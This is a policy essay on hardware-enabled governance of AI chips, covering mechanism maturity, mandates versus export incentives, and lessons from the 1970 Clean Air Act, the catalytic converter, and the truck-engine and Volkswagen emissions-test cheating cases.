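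Much of the existing research concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The enclosure must also protect the chip while the power is off, including during shipping, and it makes repairs harder. False alarms could be expensive because each one could put a working chip out of use. If each chip in a cluster of 100,000 had one false alarm every 50 years, the operator would face 2,000 a year.

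Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would combine all these mechanisms. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit inside the enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. It could read all data entering or leaving the chip, sign statements about that data and, if its owner or a government wished, enforce rules. It would block the chip unless it received a firmware update about every three months. A group of states could share control, so that no government could change the rules alone.

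Petrie and his co-authors write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that they are confident "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. This concession is serious because they want rival states to be able to trust the device.

### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor how people use chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. He rates each on a four-point scale, adapted from the nine "technology readiness levels" that engineers use.

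| Rating | Readiness levels | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud companies' usage records, physical inspection |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof-of-training, hardware off-switches, flexible guarantees |
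| Speculative | 1 | An idea with no clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

Several mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is often much further along than a secure one. For instance, Ansari rates hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". This is compatible with the estimate that firmware licensing could arrive within a year, because a firmware lock that stops a dishonest reseller might be ready long before one that stops a state.

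His main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. Rival states would want evidence that does not depend on trust, and ordinary inspection provides little. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but inspectors in a data center would find no physical trace of what the chips had computed.

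Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Four of them (metering, proof-of-training, flexible guarantees and off-switches) have no working prototype, but he rates physical inspection as deployable now and controls on the chipmaking supply chain as near-term or better. States could therefore start to verify a limited treaty on the number and location of chips without waiting for new hardware.

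Ansari based the ratings on his own reading of published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. He acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have more advanced technology that they haven't published. The taxonomy is therefore good evidence that published support for these mechanisms is limited, but weaker evidence about what Nvidia could build if it had to.

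### A staged path and its timetable

CNAS proposed in 2024 that governments introduce on-chip mechanisms in three stages. The first would use firmware updates to add an early form of operating licence to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS meant this as an extra precaution on exports already planned, not as a reason to allow more. The second stage would introduce tamper-evident hardware, which may be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. In the third, later generations of chips would work towards full "tamper-proofing", which would make inspections less necessary.

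CNAS bases the security needed on three kinds of opponent. The first will spend little and badly wants to avoid discovery. The second will spend a lot but still wants to hide what it has done. The third, the hardest to defend against, will spend heavily and doesn't care who finds out.

Tamper-evident hardware deters only people who expect an inspection and fear its result. It could therefore work well for chips at an approved site, or under a treaty that gives inspectors access. It is much less useful for chips already smuggled into China, where no American inspector will see the broken seal. For export controls, moving from tamper-evident to tamper-resistant hardware therefore matters more than the staged plan might suggest.

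Estimates of the time required vary a good deal, partly because they describe different end points:

- **Firmware licensing:** possibly within a year, on chips that already have the right security features.
- **A prototype of flexible guarantees:** around 18 months of concerted work, according to an early report on the idea that Hastings-Woodhouse cites.
- **Adequate hardware security:** 18 months to four years of work by leading chip firms, according to CNAS.
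- **Treaty-grade mechanisms in wide use:** six to eight years or more, according to Ansari.

Ansari's development figures come from the same 2024 report as the CNAS range, so his total does not independently support that range. Most of the other estimates come from people who want governments to pursue the technology. They are informed guesses and could easily be too low.

CNAS published its estimate in January 2024, and 27 months later Ansari found that nobody had yet fabricated the leading designs for metering. This doesn't refute the lower figure of 18 months, which assumed that leading firms would put serious effort into the work. Ansari's finding is equally consistent with the view that firms will not build what nobody requires and the view that the task is harder than CNAS thought.

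An August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy raised more basic doubts. Its report, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, represents its authors' own views, though it is sometimes associated with RAND because one of its lead authors held a fellowship there. It warns that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. Such tests may be difficult without the chip designers' help, and some of the laboratory equipment that attackers use is getting cheaper.

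The workshop report also describes mechanisms that need major changes to chip designs as "less promising" than features that operators can add to existing chips, because the changes could take several years to reach production. But the strongest protection against tampering would probably need new hardware, so mechanisms that can be introduced quickly are likely to be easier to defeat.

RAND's own 2024 report reached a similar conclusion. It found that hardware mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy. Ansari quotes its warning that the security features on current chips "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". (A GPU is the type of processor that most AI systems run on.)

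### The case for requiring them now

Long lead times are the best reason not to wait. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace older chips. If firms had begun serious work in April 2026, Ansari's figures would put widespread use between late 2031 and spring 2034, while his window for enforcing a mandate could start to close in 2032. On the slower timetable, the mechanisms might arrive after governments had lost the power to require them.

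Advocates of a mandate can also point to a lack of demand. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that none of the usual companies has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to build hardware-enabled verification, and that the market will certainly not build it in time for the current wave of data centers. IFP does, however, see many potential customers, such as AI developers who want to prove claims about their models and cloud companies that want to show that nobody has altered a client's work.

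Chip buyers want protection from outsiders, and Nvidia built a trusted execution environment into the H100 to meet that demand. The same demand may fund part of the technology needed for verification features, such as a meter or workload check. But enforcement features, such as an off-switch or a tamper-resistant enclosure, protect a regulator from the buyer, and few buyers will pay extra to restrict their own control of a chip. The argument for a mandate is therefore much stronger for enforcement features than for verification features.

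CNAS adds that governments could require the features in the most powerful chips, leave them dormant, and switch them on if AI became more dangerous. An early mandate could therefore be a low-burden precaution, but only if the features still work when a government needs them. By then, attackers might have had years to study the hardware. Frequent upgrades would help, because each new generation of chips could fix the flaws of the last. The workshop report puts the working life of an AI chip at about three years.

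### The case against: no standard to write

A regulator that sets a performance standard needs an objective test of whether a firm has met it. A standard for an AI chip's enclosure would require that a hostile state be unable to get in, and no existing test can establish this.

Whether hardware counts as tamper-proof depends on the attacker. The workshop report calls hardware "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to break it, and "tamper-resistant" if breaking it is too expensive for some of them but not all. A regulator would have to decide which attackers are relevant and estimate what they can do, even though states keep their best methods secret.

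FIPS 140 is a starting point, but the workshop report says it would need additions to cover high-performance chips and attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* supports putting hardware security into export rules but says the lack of suitable standards is often a bottleneck.

A government could avoid the problem by prescribing a particular enclosure, because an official can easily check whether a chip has the required part. But this design standard would commit the whole industry to one design before anyone knew that it worked. It would also conflict with the workshop report's advice to vary the designs of AI chips so that an attacker who defeats one cannot defeat them all.

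These objections apply to a mandate now, and research could remove them. rebuilding.tech sensibly distinguishes between timing-based location checks, which use functions that chips already have, and unproven features. It considers a blanket requirement reasonable for the location checks, but warns that extending it to unproven features could backfire by forcing firms to install mechanisms that "are not yet commercially viable".

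### Inducing the technology without requiring it

Governments can instead give chipmakers a commercial reason to build the features. The most developed proposal is Tao Burga's rebuilding.tech plan for conditional export controls, written for the export rules of January 2025. Under those rules, a firm in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would cut the limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. The certificate would let a chipmaker sell each buyer in those countries up to 1,500 more chips a year without a licence, worth $37.5 million at $25,000 a chip.

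The plan handles uncertainty better than a mandate would. Officials would set security goals, and chip firms would have to prove that their products met them. Burga's draft rule would recognise location checks after 60 days and features that throttle chips after ten months. Ten months looks very optimistic for secure hardware, but a firm that missed the date would lose only the extra sales. If a certified feature turned out easy to bypass, the government could revoke the certificate, and exports would never have exceeded the old limit.

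One weakness of the draft rule is that it would accept location checks alone, provided they were hard to tamper with. A firm that wanted the extra sales would probably build only those checks and not the more difficult features. The government would need to offer a larger reward for offline licensing to get firms to build it.

Burga cites as a precedent a 2016 rule change that exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the exporter encrypted it to a high standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that comply. But strong encryption already existed in 2016, so the example shows that export terms can spread an existing technology but doesn't show that they can get a new one developed.

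CNAS would offer greater rewards than Burga, possibly including a less restrictive licensing policy for exports to lower-risk customers in China. Burga rules out such exports to China and Russia because a motivated state might circumvent any mechanism. His position is safer as long as nobody can test chips against such an attacker.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewards that do not involve exports, including tax credits, preference in government purchasing, and public honours for AI companies that invest in safety. He cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, whose tax credit encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases, and hundreds of new treatments followed. Arbel writes about AI developers, not chipmakers, but a research credit could similarly lead a rich chipmaker to assign its next team of engineers to hardware security.

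His comparison with Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and built a reputation on safety, is weaker because an off-switch restrains the customer who pays for it rather than protecting them as a seat belt does. Government purchasing looks more promising, because an agency that uses AI chips for secret work has its own reasons to want tamper protection.

Development contracts would address the lack of evidence most directly. IFP proposes a three-year public programme, costing around $30 million, to produce a mature prototype and help industry agree on standards. The programme would aim for readiness level 5 or 6, which is still only "near-term" on Ansari's scale, so companies would have to complete the development. A later CNAS paper (2024) also recommended direct funding and public-private partnerships, alongside conditional export licences.

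Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a defence contract with Nvidia as part of a plan for a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. The contract would give researchers the chip designer's cooperation, which they might otherwise lack, according to the workshop report. It would be partly compulsory, though, since she suggests using the Defense Production Act to make Nvidia prioritise the work.

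A contract pays for a prototype but gives nobody a reason to install it. Export terms could provide that reason. Of these approaches, contracts are the best place to begin, because they could produce the tests and standards that certificates and mandates both need. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* would similarly have governments wait for a working design before requiring the technology for certain uses, such as data centers in less trusted countries.

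## The 1970 Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The standard example of technology-forcing is the set of amendments to the Clean Air Act that Congress made on 31 December 1970. They required 1975 model-year cars to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the limits for 1970 models allowed. A 90 percent cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. No car on the market came close to meeting these limits, and Congress left the carmakers to work out how to build one that did.

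Earlier federal laws had limited regulators to what was already feasible. The D.C. Circuit appeals court's ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) quotes the health secretary telling Congress in 1967 that the technology "has tended to meander along" until regulation pulled it forward. According to Johnson, in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, the president of the automotive engineers' society supported the 1970 law because, as he wrote that year, individual customers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

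Congress also let carmakers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 limits for one year. The EPA could grant a suspension only if it was essential to the public interest, the company had made all good faith efforts to meet the limits, and the company had shown that the technology would not be available in time. The EPA also could not grant one if a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences had indicated that the technology was available.

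### What existed before the law

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe containing a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets, thinly coated with metal, usually platinum or palladium. On the metal's surface, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in the exhaust react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water, at a much lower temperature than a flame would need. The reaction does not use up the metal, so a converter can last for years. This "two-way" converter removes little of the nitrogen oxides, which have to lose oxygen rather than gain it. A "three-way" converter treats all three pollutants, but only if the engine burns fuel and air in almost exactly the right proportions, which requires an oxygen sensor and electronic control. Lead, which refiners then added to petrol, coats the metal and stops either kind of converter from working.

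The idea of the catalytic converter was well known by 1970. In the late 1950s Ford had publicised a device that used vanadium pentoxide as a catalyst, and it had tested the device on cars, though not extensively. This comes from a Justice Department memorandum reprinted in a Senate Committee on Public Works hearing record, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). In 1964 California certified four exhaust devices, some of them catalytic, from firms outside the car industry, though against much looser limits than those of 1970. By the late 1960s one of these firms, Universal Oil Products, was supplying catalysts to General Motors (GM).

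In 1970, nobody had a converter that could bring an ordinary car under the new limits and keep it there for 50,000 miles, which the law treated as a car's useful life. Nobody had made converters by the million either. On the three levels of maturity used for chip mechanisms, the converter was at the prototype level, closer to ping-based location verification than to a tamper-resistant compute meter. But the limits were well beyond what those prototypes could do, so the law did require engineers to solve unsolved problems.

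### The 1969 antitrust settlement

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported an alleged delay going back to 1953. Part of the suit concerned a connector that burned off crankcase fumes and cost the buyer only $5 to $10. The government also said executives had called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies then installed them.

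The Justice Department memorandum, which draws on documents and testimony given to a grand jury, describes the history of the 1966 models in detail. California law then required exhaust controls only after the state had certified at least two devices, so a carmaker that demonstrated a working device would help trigger the requirement for itself and its rivals. In the early 1960s, people in Detroit told visiting California officials that the industry's solution was probably seven to ten years away. In March 1964, the trade association announced that its members aimed to have their 1967 models comply.

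Ford was privately preparing to comply a year before the 1967 date, but an internal document recommended that the date "remain our public posture". That June, California certified the four outside devices, which meant that the 1966 models would need controls. In August the carmakers announced that they would be ready with their own systems.

Chrysler had nearly broken with the other automakers. It had developed a package of engine adjustments and supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars that included it, and the county decided to buy Chryslers wherever it could. According to the memorandum, the other companies resented the sale, and Chrysler went back to going along with them.

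The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, according to the court in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The settlement barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices, restrict publicity about them or share confidential information on them. They also needed written permission to file joint statements with regulators about whether they could meet a standard by a given date. The Semiconductor Industry Association's description of chip tracking as "potentially infeasible" is a similar joint statement, though nobody has accused its members of collusion.

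The settlement alone proves little about whether the carmakers conspired, because there was no trial and the companies admitted nothing. In the private lawsuits that followed, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. The memorandum is a prosecutor's account, though it acknowledges that the evidence did not show a boycott of the outside devices.

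The Ford document is better evidence than the settlement because it records both what the company was preparing to do and what it would tell the public. It shows that Ford understated its readiness by one year. The estimate of seven to ten years was off by much more, but the people who gave it may have believed it. The memorandum also quotes a GM research manager's private comments on Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. He thought it would be hard to refute the charge that the industry used its findings only under pressure from legislators and the public.

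California's rule also hurt the firms that had invented the alternatives. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), carmakers used none of the four certified devices, and many independent developers left the field because they thought the state's process was too unreliable to justify investment. The association calls California's early approach "technology-following". The Chip Security Act's "feasible and appropriate" limit has a similar weakness, because chip firms benefit from appearing unready when the law is enacted.

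### The fight over the 1975 deadline

Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and GM soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, held hearings and subpoenaed data from other manufacturers and from suppliers. Of the 500 test cars in the evidence, only one had met both limits, and none had run for 50,000 miles. He still refused all the applications in May 1972, because he predicted the companies could meet the limits in the time left.

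His prediction relied on a simple formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The deterioration factor allows for wear of the converter, and whether a car is predicted to meet the limit depends heavily on the value used. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. The EPA's figures for Ford averaged about 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with use. The figures were this low partly because the agency assumed that owners would replace the converter once. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles would be 0.24 grams per mile with the EPA's factor, below the limit of 0.41, and 0.75 grams with the Academy's, nearly twice the limit.

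The EPA had even less evidence for GM, which had concentrated on a different type of catalyst. The agency calculated how GM cars without converters would perform if fitted with converters tested mainly by Ford. The Academy had concluded that the technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger companies might succeed if regulators allowed replacement converters, averaged the results across cars and ensured a supply of suitable fuel.

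The carmakers went to court, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA. The court agreed that "available" did not have to mean available in 1972. The agency could predict progress during the time remaining, but it had to show that its method was reliable. The court anticipated that the EPA might argue that one working light bulb is enough to prove the principle, and answered that "we do not yet have one that has worked".

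The court decided how much proof to demand by comparing the harm from two possible mistakes. If the EPA wrongly granted a delay, the air would be dirtier than necessary for a year, which the court considered a modest harm because the 1974 limits already cut hydrocarbons by 80 percent and carbon monoxide by 69 percent from uncontrolled levels. If the EPA wrongly refused a delay, companies might be unable to sell their cars, in an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs.

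An EPA official had argued the opposite at the hearings, saying that the agency could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused a suspension, but could hardly reimpose them after companies had relied on one. The court replied that late relief would punish whichever company had done best. Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If GM failed and the EPA then relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would have spent money on cars that were cleaner but drove worse than GM's.

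The judges also doubted that the EPA would use its legal power to stop the big three from selling cars. They expected the agency to lower the standard to whatever the slowest of the three could manage. This is a serious weakness in any mandate on a few indispensable firms, because each can expect relief if it fails to comply.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the EPA should reconsider, but thought judges were unqualified to assess its statistics. He would have required the agency to let outsiders challenge its methods before it decided. That would be a good rule for chip mechanisms too, although governments may want to keep some evidence about attacks secret.

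### What the second round of evidence showed

Ruckelshaus held new hearings in March 1973. By then, six GM test cars had completed 50,000 miles, of which three had met the 1975 limits and two had nearly met them. He found that models accounting for 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass the certification tests. This was much closer to his original prediction than to the companies' claim that catalysts were not yet effective enough.

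The companies had also overstated how often converters failed. Some claimed failure rates of 10 to 20 percent, and Chrysler as much as 40 percent, but they often counted any physical damage as a failure. The EPA compared five melted or cracked converters with 14 intact ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked. One badly melted Chrysler converter still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

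The carmakers' warnings about production were more credible. GM had compressed its normal schedule for buying and testing machinery, and the industry would need more than ten million converters in the first year. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted this argument if the carmakers had been the only ones making it. But two suppliers of converter parts, the Walker Manufacturing Company and W. R. Grace, gave similar warnings, although a delay would cost them sales. A regulator can usefully check claims that a mandate is infeasible against the views of suppliers that would profit from it, since they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

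In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. The Senate Committee on Public Works printed the figures, in grams per mile:

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, national | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 interim limit, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
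| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

He set the Californian limits so that every 1975 passenger car sold there would need a converter. California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so the companies would have to make roughly a million converters at first and ten million later. Elsewhere, most models could meet the interim limits without a converter. California also had its own inspectors and a long record of enforcing stricter rules.

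Of everything in this episode, a chip regulator could most directly copy the staged introduction. For example, a government could first require location verification for exports to a few countries and learn what goes wrong before extending the rule. The staged introduction resembles CSET's proposal for a testing period, except that Ruckelshaus already knew which device he wanted the companies to try.

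The cost was moderate. The Academy estimated that the emission controls on a 1975 car with a converter would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, and that the converter itself would account for $57.

### Converters arrive and the deadlines slip

Converters were useless unless the oil industry supplied petrol with almost no lead. In December 1972 the EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Oil companies disagreed about whether they could keep the fuel that clean on its way to filling stations. Amoco was fairly confident, while Texaco did not think it could deliver petrol with less than 0.07 grams per gallon. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the phase-down of lead in American petrol to 1974, when the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded fuel for new cars with converters.

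Two-way converters arrived on 1975 models and three-way converters in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Carmakers fitted the two-way version to most of their 1975 cars nationwide, including many that could have met the emissions standards without it, partly because engineers could tune an engine for better fuel economy if a converter cleaned up the exhaust.

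In a message held by the Ford Library, President Gerald Ford said he had received information about possible health hazards from emission controls first used on 1975 cars. The main worry was that catalytic converters could turn sulphur in the fuel into sulphuric acid. Ford's experts disagreed about the data but generally accepted that nobody could accurately predict the harm from tightening the limits at once. Regulators had studied converters for years, but this problem became prominent only as the cars went on sale.

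The court had described the 1976 deadline as an absolute judgment by Congress, but Congress later postponed it. The hydrocarbon limit stayed at 1.5 grams for 1977 to 1979 models, and the original limit of 0.41 grams took effect with the 1980 models, five years late. The carbon monoxide limit of 3.4 grams followed in 1981, six years late, with temporary waivers for some models. For nitrogen oxides, Congress replaced the original limit of 0.4 grams with a limit of 1.0 gram for 1981. The original limit did not apply nationally until the 1994 models, 18 years late.

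So the law produced the technology, but late. The delays matter less than they might seem, because the interim limits kept falling and companies had to keep improving their cars. Even the 1975 national limits were about 83 percent below the emissions of an uncontrolled car. A partly effective exhaust control cleans the air in proportion to how well it works, whereas a chip lock with a firmware flaw may give no partial benefit.

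### What the courts let regulators demand

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the broader law in *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), which concerned power plants. A St Louis utility argued that the EPA should not have approved Missouri's clean-air plan because the utility could not feasibly meet the plan's sulphur dioxide limits. The Court unanimously rejected the argument. It said that the 1970 requirements had a "technology-forcing character" and that Congress meant them to make companies develop controls that might look infeasible at the time. A state could choose to force technology and accept that it might lose an industry if the technology was never developed.

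A company could not defeat the plan itself by arguing that compliance was infeasible, but it could use that argument to get more time. The utility had already received one-year exemptions from the state and could apply for more. Companies could argue infeasibility before state agencies and possibly state courts. The EPA could also allow a "reasonable" time for compliance when it found a violation.

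The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981) gives the clearest account of what an agency must show. The EPA had set a limit of 0.20 grams of soot per mile for diesel cars, starting in 1985. Diesels tested in 1979 emitted between 0.23 and 0.84 grams, so the dirtiest would need a cut of about 76 percent. The agency was relying on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that catches soot and periodically burns it off. The most durable one reported to the EPA had lasted 12,800 of the required 50,000 miles, in gentle driving, while catching about 55 percent of the soot.

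GM argued that nobody could say when the device would be ready. The court upheld the limit anyway, and said that an agency predicting a future technology has to do three things:

1. answer any theoretical objections to the technology
2. identify the major steps needed to refine it
3. give plausible reasons to believe that industry can complete each step in the time available

The EPA met this test. Nobody disputed that a filter could catch soot and burn it off. Both sides agreed on what problems remained, chiefly durability, and research had progressed quickly in the previous 18 months. GM itself had said that production was possible for the 1985 model year.

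The D.C. Circuit distinguished this case from *International Harvester* mainly by the time available. In 1973 the carmakers were about to commit to production, so a late change would have hurt the companies that had prepared. In 1980 they had two to two and a half years to finish the design and about as long again to prepare for production, so the EPA could relax the limit before any company had built factories to meet it. The agency had also reinterpreted failing test results in the earlier case, whereas here it openly predicted progress.

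The trap-oxidizer was not ready in time, and the EPA later postponed the limit to the 1987 models. A prediction that a court finds reasonable can still be wrong, which is why being able to adjust a deadline early is so valuable.

Among the chip proposals, an agency could probably meet the same three-part test for location pings. It could not currently meet the test for a tamper-resistant enclosure, because nobody can yet list the steps needed to keep out a well-equipped state or estimate how long they would take.

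### Why it worked, and how much credit the law deserves

The best evidence that the standards led to inventions comes from patents. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) compares patents for emission-control technologies with a detailed history of the federal standards enacted between 1970 and 1998. It found that both carmakers and parts suppliers innovated in response and introduced more advanced controls. American firms also became more innovative than their foreign rivals for a time.

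This supports the usual account, but no American carmakers were exempt from the law and could serve as a comparison group. Foreign firms had to meet the same limits on cars they sold in the United States, so comparing American firms with them cannot isolate the law's effect. A patent also doesn't show that the invention made cars cleaner. Still, the timing and subject of the patents make it hard to believe that the standards had no effect, especially as buyers would not pay for clean exhaust.

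*Forcing technological change*, a companion study by Lee, Veloso and colleagues, examined how carmakers and their suppliers organised research when the rules demanded more than the companies could do. Supplier involvement was probably important. Catalyst firms could make money only if carmakers had to buy their products, so the law gave them a reason to solve the problem and to tell regulators about their progress. Similar firms had given up in the 1960s because no such demand existed.

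Gerard and Lave's case history of the 1970 amendments, *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), emphasises three influences on the outcome: whether the industry believed the EPA would enforce the standards, how strongly competition drove research, and how uncertain the technology was. The record of the suspension hearings fits this account. The threat to shut down the whole industry was not credible, but a company that fell behind alone took a real risk. The 1969 antitrust settlement barred the companies from agreeing to fall behind together. It may have helped the 1970 law to work, although nobody has measured its effect.

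The hearings on waiver requests gave regulators information that the companies had little reason to volunteer. A company that wanted a delay had to hand over its test results, and the EPA could check them against its rivals' results. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* draws on federal records and interviews to describe how the EPA's assessments between 1972 and 1975 produced knowledge for the agency, the carmakers, their suppliers and consumer groups.

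Congress had expected the law to push carmakers towards new kinds of engine, and many experts in the early 1970s thought that the ordinary piston engine would always be too dirty. But the companies had invested billions of dollars in that engine, so they concentrated on cleaning its exhaust instead. Ruckelshaus found that rotary, stratified-charge and light diesel engines could all meet the 1975 limits, but that companies could not switch to them quickly enough. A short deadline favoured a device that manufacturers could add to existing cars. California's later attempt to force electric cars required a much bigger change.

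The experts were wrong about the piston engine. Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues report in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 percent since standards began in 1967. They attribute most of the fall to exhaust standards, using several research designs and half a century of data. Some companies later used defeat devices to make cars look cleaner in tests than on the road, but this cheating accounts for only a small part of the fall.

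The same economists dispute the law's efficiency rather than its effect. Exhaust standards apply to new vehicles and do nothing to remove old ones, which produce most of the pollution, so a given reduction costs more than necessary. In 1973, the D.C. Circuit had warned that drivers might keep their old cars if new ones were expensive or unpleasant to drive. A chip mandate would likewise not cover chips already sold.

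## Cheating on vehicle emissions tests

Emissions rules have also faced determined adversaries among the firms they regulated. From the late 1980s until 2015, several makers of cars and truck engines sold products that met the limits in the official test but polluted far more on the road. These cases are better evidence than the catalytic converter of how a mandate fares when somebody is trying to get round it, because a company, unlike a pollutant, can adapt to the controls.

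The firms could cheat because the test was predictable. In the laboratory, a vehicle or engine runs through a fixed sequence of speeds and loads that its maker knows in advance. The American test for heavy diesel engines lasted 20 minutes. The software that controls a modern engine can recognise such a sequence, or cut back the pollution controls in conditions the sequence leaves out.

A defeat device is a part or piece of software used to cheat on emissions tests. The US definition for heavy vehicles, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 86.004-2 Definitions*), covers devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions reasonably likely in normal use. It makes exceptions if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the vehicle needs protection from damage or accident, if the engine is starting, and for certain emergencies in vehicles such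 as ambulances. Engineers need some of these exceptions, but firms can also use them to defend software that mainly saves fuel or money.

### The 1998 settlement with truck-engine makers

In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges that they had installed defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the seven had 95 percent of the US market. Their engines met the nitrogen oxide limit during the 20-minute test but emitted up to three times the limit on the highway. There, the engine's computer switched to a setting that saved fuel but produced more nitrogen oxides, as DieselNet's *US diesel engine makers reach $1 billion deal with the EPA* (1998) explains. The fuel savings gave truck owners little reason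 to complain.

The government estimated that the engines emitted 1.3 million tons of excess nitrogen oxides in 1998 alone. That was 6 percent of the total from US cars, trucks and industry, and as much as another 65 million cars would have produced.

The civil penalty was $83.4 million, a record for an environmental case at the time but only about $64 per engine. The companies also had to spend more than $850 million on cleaner new engines, cleaner rebuilds of old ones, recalls and testing. They had to spend another $109.5 million on other projects, including research. By October 2002, their new engines had to be cleaner than the law required.

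The companies denied breaking the law and said the EPA had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. The settlement did not resolve that dispute. Even if the companies were right, the official test had failed to control pollution on the highway for about ten years.

The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 by running its own test on one company's engine. In the fight over the 1975 car deadline, the agency had learned a lot by comparing rival companies' results. That method would have worked badly here, because almost the whole industry was doing the same thing.

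The case had precedents. In 1995, General Motors paid $45 million to settle a case involving 500,000 Cadillacs that emitted more carbon monoxide when the climate control was on. In June 1998, Honda settled similar charges for $267 million and Ford for $7.8 million.

### Volkswagen

In 2006, eight years after the truck-engine settlement, Volkswagen began to develop software that cheated on the emissions test for diesel cars, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Volkswagen maintains in the report that its management board did not know until 2015. The software detected when a car was being tested and turned the full emissions controls on only then, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The company sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. Those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and those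 with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times. Worldwide, Volkswagen had installed the main type of engine involved in roughly 11 million vehicles.

A small university study exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three European diesel cars in California. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the award was about $69,000. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on five routes that included highways, city streets and hills. They also drove one nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. California's regulator then tested two of the three in its laboratory.

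Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these results for nitrogen oxides:

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| Third car | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on hilly roads | Not tested |

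The third car used the same type of exhaust treatment as the Passat. Its results suggest that technology already on sale could meet the limit in most driving, so Volkswagen could not easily blame its cheating on an impossible standard.

The engineers did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing conclusions about other cars from a sample of three. Volkswagen did not admit to regulators that it had cheated until September 2015, nearly 16 months after the engineers' report in May 2014. An outside test can reveal a discrepancy, but usually only an agency with legal powers can make the company explain it.

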